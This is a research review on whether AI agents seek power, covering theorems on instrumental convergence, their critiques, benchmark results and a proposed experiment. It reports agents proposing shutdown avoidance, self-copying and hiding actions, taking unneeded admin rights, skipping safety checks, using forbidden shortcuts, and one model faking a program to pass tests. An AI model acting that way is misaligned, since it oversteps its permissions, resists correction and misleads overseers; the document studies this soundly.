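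An agent that always takes the dead end is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does. But a procedure that ignores its setting and picks one of the four outcomes at random meets the condition, because it is more likely to pick from the larger set under every setting. So meeting the condition is not evidence that an agent wants power or anything else.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early reinforcement-learning method, never learned to leave the first room. It would have stayed there even if a sword in another room had carried more reward, so it was not retargetable away from the first room. An agent trained with a method that explores better might stay in the first room for a key when the key carries more reward than the sword, and leave when the rewards are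 swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power. This is plausible, because developers want methods that can train an agent for almost any task. It also means that when weak agents don't seek power, the reason may be that they lack the ability.

However, the result depends on whether the agent's goals concern its immediate actions or their distant consequences. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder on its first move. If the agent chooses among five first moves by their immediate rewards, four-fifths of the rearrangements favour a move other than climbing down, and the player dies. If it chooses by where it will end up much later, most rearrangements favour climbing down, because staying alive leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli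 accept that their result is less worrying for agents that are retargetable only over immediate actions.

### Agents whose goals come from training

Both theorems count possible settings as if any of them could occur, but developers choose rewards and train agents on them. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents by asking which goals are compatible with training. A goal is compatible if everything the agent did in training would have been the best way to pursue it.

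In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. The agent could learn either to get the coin or to reach the end, since both goals lead to the same behavior. If someone then moves the coin, an agent that learned to reach the end will run past it.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. From there, it can't reach any situation it met in training. Rearranging the rewards of the new situations therefore doesn't change its behaviour in training, so a rearranged goal is just as compatible with its training as the original. If a compatible goal favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly makes it prefer to carry on, because it can then collect the larger reward many times. If there are nine such states, at least nine times as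 many of the rearranged goals favour carrying on as favour shutting down.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a definite goal, that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely, and that the agent gives great weight to rewards in the distant future. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Equal likelihood is perhaps the hardest assumption to accept, because training methods favour some solutions over others. An agent that has learned to stop when asked in thousands of different situations will probably not treat the next request as completely unrelated. But the result does show that good behaviour in training may be weak evidence of what an agent will do when it first has a chance to gain real power.

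Turner has since criticized how people read the original theorem. In a warning added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in May 2023, he calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of making AI systems want what their developers intend. The post treats a reward function as the agent's goal, but in practice reward is a signal that adjusts the network during training, and the network need not end up pursuing it. Turner adds that the follow-up work on retargetable agents treated reward functions more realistically, but he directs readers to another post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He was rejecting one argument for expecting AI to seek power, and he still worried that it would. A year later, he argued that training might make AI want power for its own sake.

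### Whether agents pursue what would be useful

Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to separate three claims that writers often combine. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, but Thorstad finds that the theorems support something much closer to the weakest.

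Part of the gap comes from agents having several goals. A person tempted to rob someone also cares about other people and the law. An agent's other goals could limit its pursuit of power in the same way, so anyone predicting catastrophe has to argue that those goals will be weak or missing. Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is different from taking over. He cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

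Thorstad's sharpest objection is to the counting of states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it does something like counting sheep. In the fork example, if 27 of these states replaced the dead end and the junction still led to three outcomes, 90% of reward assignments would have their best outcome in Dreamland. Either most agents really would choose Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to remove, or counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

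One could reply that an agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but notes that it abandons the method of the original proof. To group states by whether an agent would care about the difference, we need to know something about what it cares about. I think this objection succeeds against using the theorems to calculate how likely AI is to seek power. It is weaker against the ordinary observation that many useful projects need money, time and working equipment.

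Thorstad gives a related example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 ways to reassign these values, 18 rank a crime highest, the same proportion as in the fork example. This doesn't mean that a kind person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because people's values come from upbringing and experience. An agent's values come from training, so the number of bad possibilities is likewise a poor guide to their probability.

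This is persuasive where training has shaped the relevant values well. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem covers the opposite case, in which training leaves an agent's values in new situations completely open. Real agents probably fall in between. Thorstad argues that capable language models are closer to the first case because they understand morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But an agent that understands a rule may still break it when doing so would help, and its answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do.

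### A theorem about taking resources

The result that comes closest to showing accumulation is older than Turner's. It comes from a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad (2024) examines in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the model, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. Some strategies in a region are "cheap lunches", meaning that they return at least the resources the agent invests. The agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever a cheap lunch there lets it do better elsewhere, and it will still take resources from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. For instance, if events in a region can change the value the agent gets by at most 10 units, it will take the resources there when a cheap lunch brings 12 units elsewhere.

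Thorstad accepts the mathematics but finds the conclusion unsurprising, since an agent that doesn't care about humanity will obviously not treat people well. Developers would presumably give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then move resources into it. They could also limit how much value the agent can gain in total, make it averse to risk, or give it rules against certain acts. Thorstad admits that these remedies might be technically difficult. The model is still useful because it shows that accumulation requires resources worth more than the effort of taking them and an agent that always has a better use for them elsewhere.

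### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Tarsney defends part of the claim about power without relying on reinforcement learning. An agent's position determines which lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as a large supply of an all-purpose resource might, almost every agent will prefer it.

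Gallow has objected that a similar definition can make power useful by definition, so that the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also bear on what risks agents will take. An agent that would gain from a more powerful position may accept some chance of a bad outcome to reach it.

However, real choices usually close some possibilities while opening others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please dislikes only one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine, while an agent that is hard to please wants only one.

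| The agent's position | Chance of a good outcome if easy to please | Chance of a good outcome if hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule out one outcome | 100% | 11% |
| Can make one outcome three times as likely as each other one | 92% | 25% |

The first agent prefers the first position and the second agent prefers the second, so ranking the positions by power can't predict both choices. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions can do this for every way of generating goals at random, so we often need to know something about an agent's goals before we can tell what seeking power would mean for it.

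This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Tarsney therefore expects the claim to be more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and less predictive for one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power can mean giving up a quiet life.

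An agent can also have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all give in to any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney's account leaves open Thorstad's question about how far agents would go, because we can know that an agent would prefer absolute power without knowing what it would do to get it.

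### What the theorems mean for the argument from animals

These results are about power as a means, so they don't need evidence from animals, and they don't explain a drive for control. The optimal agent takes the dead end whenever the best outcome is there, and it never gives anything up for an option it knows is useless. In the experiment by Catania, de Souza and Ono, the yellow key offered the same food as the green one, but later. An optimal pigeon that understood this would have been indifferent to the yellow key, but the real birds shifted slightly towards it.

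The theorems offer some indirect support for the idea that reward could teach an agent to prefer having options, because what helps with most goals may also help with most training tasks. But developers don't choose tasks by assigning rewards at random, so whether spare options usually help depends on the tasks, for example on whether equipment fails or instructions change halfway through.

### When a small preference would grow

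An agent that likes options for their own sake might still be content with two. How many it acquires depends on how much it values each additional option and what it must give up to get it. The table compares three agents that start with one option and can acquire more, though the extra options are useless for their tasks.

| What the agent likes | Options it ends up with at a cost of 0.01 each | Options it ends up with at a cost of 0.0001 each |
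|---|---|---|
| Having a choice at all, worth 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each doubling of its options, worth 0.1 | 14 | About 1,440 |
| Each additional option, worth 0.1 | No limit | No limit |

The first agent's liking can be fully satisfied, the third agent's can't be satisfied at all, and the second's lies in between. All three would prefer two keys to one. Most of the animal experiments compare having a choice with having none, so they can't distinguish these agents. The bonus in Munuera and colleagues' model of human choice can't distinguish them either, because participants never chose between more than two pictures.

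If options become a hundred times cheaper, the second agent holds about a hundred times as many, although its preference hasn't changed. Diminishing returns don't guarantee that it will ever stop buying. If what it already owns makes the next option cheaper, as money can make it easier to earn more money, the cost may fall as fast as the benefit. Suppose the agent pays 0.05/*k* for the next option when it has *k* options. The benefit of one more is always at least 0.1/*k*, so the agent keeps buying for as long as options are for sale.

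A long horizon makes it worthwhile to give up more reward now for a resource that brings reward later. Suppose an agent must give up 50 points to acquire a resource that then brings 1 point at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted benefits add up to 10 points, because 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the agent should not acquire it. With γ = 0.99, they add up to 100 points, and it should. An agent that works on a task for an afternoon therefore has less reason to gather resources than one that runs a business for years, even if both value options equally.

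Rivals affect an agent's chance of seizing power. Suppose success would give the agent its best possible future, worth 1, and failure would be worth 0. If its present prospects are worth *u*, it gains on average from trying only when its chance of success is above *u*. If strong rivals would stop it 95% of the time, it has reason to try only when *u* is below 0.05. If its rivals are weak and it would succeed 60% of the time, that threshold rises to 0.6, so an agent whose prospects are already worth 0.9 should still not try.

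The weakness of an agent's rivals matters less when there are enough resources for everyone. If a data centre has thousands of idle servers, an agent that keeps ten of them takes nothing from anyone. If only twelve are idle, keeping ten leaves two for everyone else.

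## Testing AI agents for a preference for options and power

No published experiment seems to have offered a trained AI agent a choice between a free branch, which leads to several options, and a forced branch, which leads to only one, with equal rewards on both, as experimenters have done with pigeons and people. Researchers have instead looked for agents that take resources, permissions or control they don't need. Whether this behavior is evidence of a preference for options depends partly on whether the task called for the resource, whether the prompt suggested taking it, whether the agent could have been imitating a familiar story, and whether it still took the resource when doing so lowered its reward.

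Early studies left most of these questions open. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large sets of test questions and found that larger models more often expressed a wish to acquire resources, but the tests measured only what models said. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues turned 134 text adventure games into a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI and scored how much agents sought power as they played, though the agents were acting out stories that people had written.

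### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning generally gives models a preference for power, a model should show a stronger preference after this training than before. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that can test this. It has 76 written scenarios in which a model might propose avoiding shutdown, copying itself, hacking a computer or hiding what it is doing. Another model judges whether each response contains such a strategy.

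*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the scenarios. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

| Stage of training | Responses with an instrumental strategy |
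|---|---|
| After the example answers | 25.0% |
| After the pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning but ended well below where it started. Between the first and final versions, the strategy disappeared from 13 scenarios and appeared in 3 new ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. In a preliminary comparison with a larger OLMo model, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

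The peak at step 200 is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses from that step, compared with 88% for the final version. The researchers also capped responses at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). If later versions reasoned for longer, some of their responses may have been cut off before they proposed anything.

The decrease is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes a model seek power. Turner's argument predicts a preference for power where gaining power helped with the training tasks. Spare servers and extra permissions are of little use in solving an equation, so the decrease is weaker evidence against his argument.

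The wording of a prompt can matter far more than the stage of training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to the same 76 scenarios. One encouraged the model to avoid disruptions and keep control of the resources it needed, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions proposed instrumental strategies 81.7% of the time with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. Hoscilowicz gives no rate for prompts without either ending, so these figures don't show how common the behaviour is by default. Hoscilowicz also didn't test any other goals, so the results don't confirm Turner's prediction that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals.

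The version of the model trained only to predict text still proposed such strategies in 25.4% of scenarios with the discouraging ending. It may have been imitating human writing, which often describes machines that resist being switched off. But models at this stage also follow instructions poorly, so the ending may have had less effect.

### Permissions that agents don't need

A broad software permission is a concrete kind of option, because it lets an agent do things its task doesn't require. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, but any of the six could complete the task. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that opens a whole workspace, including emails and files.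 The researchers made some calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and counted how often an agent used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. The rates for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%.

These figures look less like an appetite for power when compared with chance. Half the tools were broad, so an agent choosing at random would start with a broad one in about half the tasks. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks. It switched to one 13 times after trying one narrow tool and 35 times after trying two. It apparently avoided broad tools until the narrow ones seemed unreliable, as an agent would if it treated permissions as a means to an end.

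The agents also took some kinds of unneeded permission more often than others. Qwen3.5-397B took unneeded administrator rights in 42.4% of the relevant tasks and skipped safety checks in 45.7%, but chose tools that affected more users or systems than necessary in only 13.1%. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. An agent that wanted wide influence would presumably favour tools that affect many users or systems, but these agents more often chose tools that removed obstacles.

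Some of the agents may not have realised how much power a tool gave them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labelling each tool with its level of permission reduced premature use of broad tools in every model where it was common enough to measure. Irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. Agents may also be copying careless human habits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

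Training can reduce an agent's unneeded use of broad tools, but it has to target that habit. When Yang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unneeded use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training Qwen3-8B specifically to prefer narrow tools cut its unneeded use of broad ones from 64.9% to 27.0%.

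### Agents doing ordinary computer work

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them 2,800 tasks in total. For instance, an agent might have to create an account that could only read certain files, and the researchers looked for signs that it had also given itself unrestricted access. The tasks never required power-seeking, though it could be useful.

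An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and people confirmed 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate partly reflects confusion, because Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes finished a task and started the next one without waiting for instructions. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, the judge flagged every run, so the judge can detect blatant cases. But the researchers had told the judge to ignore routine use of administrator rights, so the results might miss a mild preference for such rights.

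Threatening to terminate a model that failed too many tests did not raise the rate of power-seeking, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it. Harder tasks seemed to raise it. Agents sought power in 1.0% of tasks that took them five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) report the closest existing test of intrinsic against instrumental value in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can request more or move credits from another team. The researchers varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure worked. The table shows four of the eight versions, each run 210 times.

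| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 |
| Allowed and useful | Works | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | Works | 1 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 |

Agents almost never took an allowed shortcut that did not help with their task, as one would expect if they used shortcuts only as a means to finish it. Blocking the official procedure increased shortcut use the most, while telling agents that success was critical had no effect. In a follow-up with two Gemini models on three of the tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Giving them an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18. The agents seem to have taken the shortcut more to finish the task than to gain the credits or the control.

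This is good evidence against a strong drive for power in these models, but the test could have missed a weak preference for options. Using the shortcut took extra work, which a weak preference might not have been enough to motivate. One case in 210 runs is also compatible with a true rate of over 2%. For comparison, the pigeons that preferred the branch with the spare yellow key shifted only about 2.5 percentage points. The test also counted only agents that used the shortcut, but an agent that prefers to have options might keep the shortcut available without using it.

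Other benchmarks deliberately put agents under pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) does this because models with extensive safety training rarely pick a harmful option in a neutral setting. High rates of harmful choices under pressure can reveal a real danger, but they are weak evidence of what an agent prefers without that pressure.

### Influence, cheating and liking options

An agent can have a lot of influence without wanting it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts empowerment to agents that work through text. It estimates how much the actions an agent actually took affected what happened later, whereas the original measure assumes the most influential mix of actions.

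On three of four kinds of website, agents with higher empowerment also earned more reward. Without step-by-step reasoning, an agent's empowerment in a small grid world fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. In another experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could manage an online shop. GPT-4o logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when an agent typed the correct details and about −0.09 when it typed wrong ones (the estimate can fall slightly below zero). Logging in gave the agent much more influence, but the task also required it to log in.

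A high score on this measure can also reflect wandering rather than competence. On tasks involving a copy of the website Reddit, one Qwen model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. Song and colleagues accept that an agent with high empowerment does not necessarily seek power. Their method could still help experimenters check how much control each branch of a choice test offers.

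Cheating also differs from seeking options. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent that copies the answers to a test has cheated, but it hasn't gained any lasting option. Reserving ten servers it doesn't need would give an agent more options and may not break any rule.

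In the Linux experiment, GPT-5-mini scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro for gaming its tests but lower for power-seeking. GPT-5-mini's average scores were 0.089 for gaming and 0.008 for power-seeking, compared with 0.009 and 0.060 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, GPT-5-mini failed to build a database program and made a fake one that gave the expected answers. A low cheating rate is therefore a good sign of honesty, but a poor guide to whether an agent likes having options.

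### A two-stage test for an AI agent

None of these experiments made agents give up reward for something they knew was useless.

| Evidence | Did the task call for it? | Did the prompt suggest it? | Could it be imitation? | Did it persist at a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alparslan and colleagues | Varies by scenario | Often | Very likely, of stories about AI | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | No, but faults made it look useful | No | Possibly, of careless software | Not tested |
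| Azarm and colleagues | No | No | Possibly, of system administrators | Not tested |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Only when the official procedure was blocked | No | Possibly, of office workarounds | Not tested |

A better test would adapt the two-stage choice task. Suppose an agent has to convert hundreds of files on rented servers. It earns 100 credits for each completed file and is told to finish with as many credits as possible. Before each file, it picks one of two booking pages. The free-choice page lets it choose between two servers, and the forced-choice page assigns it the server it would have chosen anyway. Both servers always work.

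The free page and the forced page should require equal effort. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious. An agent might therefore avoid the free page only because choosing a server adds a step. To prevent this, the forced page could ask the agent to type the name of its assigned server.

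Experimenters should also swap the order and names of the pages. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some models change their answer when the same two options appear in reverse order. Invented names would help avoid associations with freedom or power. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) similarly used two imaginary currencies, Tanas and Tenits, to study whether models echo statements about what people prefer.

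A consistent preference for the free page would prove little if the page cost nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that adding options at no cost, while leaving the existing ones unchanged, can never lower the best result an agent can expect. Picking the free page is then a harmless habit. The experimenters should therefore raise its price from 0 to 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 credits per file, and also sell something equally useless that adds no option, such as a longer receipt. An agent that pays as readily for the receipt is probably just ignoring small prices.

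In another version, the second server would be so slow that the agent never uses it, like the pigeons' yellow key. If the agent still paid for this server, that would be harder to explain as a wish for variety.

The agent might still pay because it doubts that its usual server will always work. To measure this doubt, the experimenters could sell a ticket that pays 100 credits if that server fails. A spare server would save the same 100 credits, so the ticket is worth as much as insurance but gives the agent no choice. If *d* is the chance of failure that the agent has in mind and *v* is the value it places on having the option for its own sake, then the most it should pay is

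ticket: 100*d*  
spare server: 100*d* + *v*.

An agent that pays up to 3 credits for the ticket and up to 5 for the spare server has *v* = 2. An unusually cautious agent might pay more for both, but caution alone shouldn't make it pay more for one than the other. The experimenters should also run some rounds in which the usual server fails 20% of the time. An agent that won't pay even 5 credits for a spare in those rounds probably hasn't understood what the spare is for.

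To test whether an agent ever has enough servers, the experimenters could sell extra ones one at a time and then lower the price. An agent that only likes having a choice should stop at two, however cheap the servers are. One that buys many more when the price falls has a weaker limit, and one that buys every server available may have none. The experimenters should count only servers beyond the maximum the task could use. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, also distinguishes seeking surplus resources from getting enough to survive.

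Another version would test whether the preference extends to power over others. The extra servers could come from a second agent that needs them, or the first agent could pay to decide which server the second agent uses. This would resemble the games in which students bought more power over a partner's earnings than they used.

Detecting small effects takes many trials. Experimenters would need about 3,100 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52.5%. That many choices are easy to collect from a language model, but they should cover many kinds of work, because the answers to a single repeated prompt could all reflect the same quirk of wording.

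### Which results would count

An agent would give the strongest evidence of an intrinsic preference if it kept paying for a server it never uses, paid less for the ticket and the receipt, and did the same under new names and in unfamiliar tasks. If the experimenters block the usual way of booking a spare, the agent should also look for another way to book one. An agent that stops paying at 0.1 credits may have a preference too weak to matter, or none. If it pays the same for the ticket as for the spare, it values the spare as insurance.

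To find out where a preference came from, experimenters should test the same model at several stages, as Alparslan and colleagues did. Experimenters could also train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with servers that often fail and the other with servers that never fail. They would then give both copies the choice test in a setting where nothing fails.

| Who pays for the useless option | Most likely explanation |
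|---|---|
| The model, even before reinforcement learning | Imitation of human writing |
| Only the copy trained with failing servers | Reinforcement of a habit that once helped |
| Both copies equally, but not the earlier model | Something else in the training |
| Neither copy | No intrinsic preference strong enough to detect |

If neither copy paid, even though spare servers had regularly helped one of them in training, that would be direct evidence against the claim that training makes agents seek options by default. If only the copy trained with failing servers paid, that would support the claim, but the agent might still seek no more than two servers.

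## Calculating how much the animal evidence should count

Until someone runs the two-stage test on AI agents, anyone who wants an estimate has to decide how much weight to give the evidence from pigeons, monkeys and people. The weight depends on how good the comparison between animals and AI is, and on how likely the animals would be to behave this way even if the comparison were wrong.

### What makes an argument from analogy strong

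An argument from analogy concludes that two things alike in some ways are also alike in another. Counting the similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But he had no evidence that these features had much to do with life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes three stricter standards that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected in the known case to whatever we want to infer, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled the spread of heat on the flow of a fluid. The amount of fluid stays the same as it flows,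 so Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

The philosopher Paul Bartha later required an argument by analogy to have a clear connection in the known case and no critical difference in the new one. Which differences are critical depends on the connection. For example, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The extra dimension of boxes undermines this guess only if the proof for rectangles relies on something that boxes lack.

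By these standards, the argument from animals is stronger if animals learn their preference for control than if they are born with it. An inborn preference may have evolved because feedback was scarce, but nobody has confirmed this, and feedback is often plentiful in training. Learning gives a firmer link to trained agents, because Karsina and colleagues created a preference for choice in students by rewarding choice, and some agents' tasks similarly reward keeping spare options.

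Meeting Bartha's conditions makes a conclusion worth investigating, but this is much weaker than making it probable. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a drug chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape. Only morphine had done this before, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. He was right, but it took tests on animals and then people to show it.

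### A worked example

The calculation needs a general law that would cover both animals and AI. Let *L* be the proposed law that optimising a system over varied environments makes it value control. Optimising here includes natural selection, learning from reward and gradient descent. All the probabilities in the calculations below are invented.

Suppose a reader gives *L* a probability of 0.4 before considering the animals. The animal findings have a probability of 0.9 if *L* is true and 0.6 if it is false. The second number is fairly high because animals could like choosing for other reasons, such as curiosity or something about evolution that training lacks. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the new probability of *L* is

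(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5.

Now suppose that AI agents seek options by default with a probability of 0.7 if *L* is true and 0.3 if it is false. Even if *L* is true, an agent's tasks may rarely reward spare options. Even if *L* is false, an agent may pick up the habit from human writing. The probability of option-seeking is then

before the animal evidence: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46  
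after it: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50.

If option-seeking grows into power accumulation in one case in five, the probability of power accumulation rises from 0.092 to 0.10, or by 0.8 percentage points. The effect shrinks at each step. *L* becomes 10 points more likely, which makes option-seeking 4 points more likely (10 times the difference between 0.7 and 0.3), and power accumulation rises by a fifth of that.

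These figures leave out agents that gather power purely as a means to some other goal.

### Related species are not separate observations

Rats, pigeons, monkeys and people have all shown a preference for choice, but they may not be four independent pieces of evidence. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. If it already liked having a choice, all four species could have inherited the preference from it. Applying the ratio of 1.5 four times, which would raise *L* from 40% to 77%, could therefore count the same evidence more than once.

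In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) showed how badly shared ancestry can mislead comparisons between species. If a biologist compares brain size with body size in eight species that form four pairs of close relatives, the sample contains about four independent observations, not eight. Felsenstein also simulated a more extreme case, with 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives and two traits that evolved independently of each other. An ordinary statistical test still found a significant relationship between the traits, because the data contained closer to three independent observations than 40. Picking species at random doesn't solve the problem, because the whole pool contains the same few groups.

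Pigeons and rats are related, so once we know that pigeons like having a choice, we can expect that rats probably do too, whether or not *L* is true. The probability might be 0.95 if *L* is true and 0.90 if it is false. The evidence from rats would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 and would raise the probability of *L* from 50% to about 51%.

Felsenstein allowed an exception for traits that respond almost immediately to selection in the present environment. A preference that each animal learns for itself is somewhat similar because it depends on the animal's surroundings as well as its ancestry. But related animals inherit similar ways of learning, so their preferences are still not fully independent.

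One remedy is to compare closely related species, because the differences between them arose only after their lineages separated. Eight species give seven independent comparisons of this kind. The monkey experiments give one, between macaques and capuchins. Most of the macaques came to prefer choosing over the yoked order, and none of the capuchins did. A single comparison cannot show what caused the difference. With many pairs, biologists could check whether species from changeable habitats like choice more than their relatives from stable ones, as we would expect from *L*.

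Testing more apes would add less, even if the results were clear, because apes are close relatives of people. The results so far are also mixed. In *Do Great Apes Choose to Choose?*, Ritvo offered three orangutans a free or a forced route on a touchscreen. All three preferred the free route at first, but their preferences varied in two control conditions.

An insect would be a better test, since its last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago. Insects do react to losing control. In *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016) put fruit flies in separate chambers and paired them up. Whenever the first fly in a pair stopped walking for more than a second, both flies got a mild electric shock until it walked again. The second fly could do nothing about the shocks. After 20 minutes, the flies without control walked less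 and more slowly than their partners, even with the shocks turned off. They recovered when they were given control.

The flies without control sometimes got shocks while walking, which could have discouraged them from walking. However, they were also slower to move when shocked at rest, which suggests that they had learned that moving didn't help. *L* concerns more than this kind of learning, though. Control over a shock is useful, and the flies never got to choose whether to have it. The same limitations apply to *Studies of learned helplessness in honey bees (Apis mellifera ligustica)* (2017), in which bees that had received inescapable shocks were later worse at avoiding shocks they could escape.

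No published study seems to have run the free-against-forced test on an invertebrate. An experimenter could let bees choose between a tunnel that leads to one feeder and a tunnel that leads to two, with the same sugar water in every feeder. If the bees preferred the second tunnel, and this preference had a separate origin, the full ratio of 1.5 might apply again. *L* would then rise from 50% to 60%, and power accumulation from 10% to 10.8%.

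### Results that go unpublished

The published experiments may also make the preference look more common or stronger than it is. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021) surveyed 210 researchers, who typically expected to publish about 80% of their studies. Inconclusive and negative results were among the most common reasons for leaving studies unpublished. The researchers also expected only about 65% of typical studies in their area to replicate. These are opinions, but *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that 13 of 21 meta-analyses that checked animal research for publication bias found evidence of it.

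Selective publication exaggerates effects even when studies are well designed. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes a simulation of 40,000 studies, each comparing two groups of ten animals, in which only significant results were published. Published studies overstated the true difference even when each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, and they overstated it more when that chance was lower.

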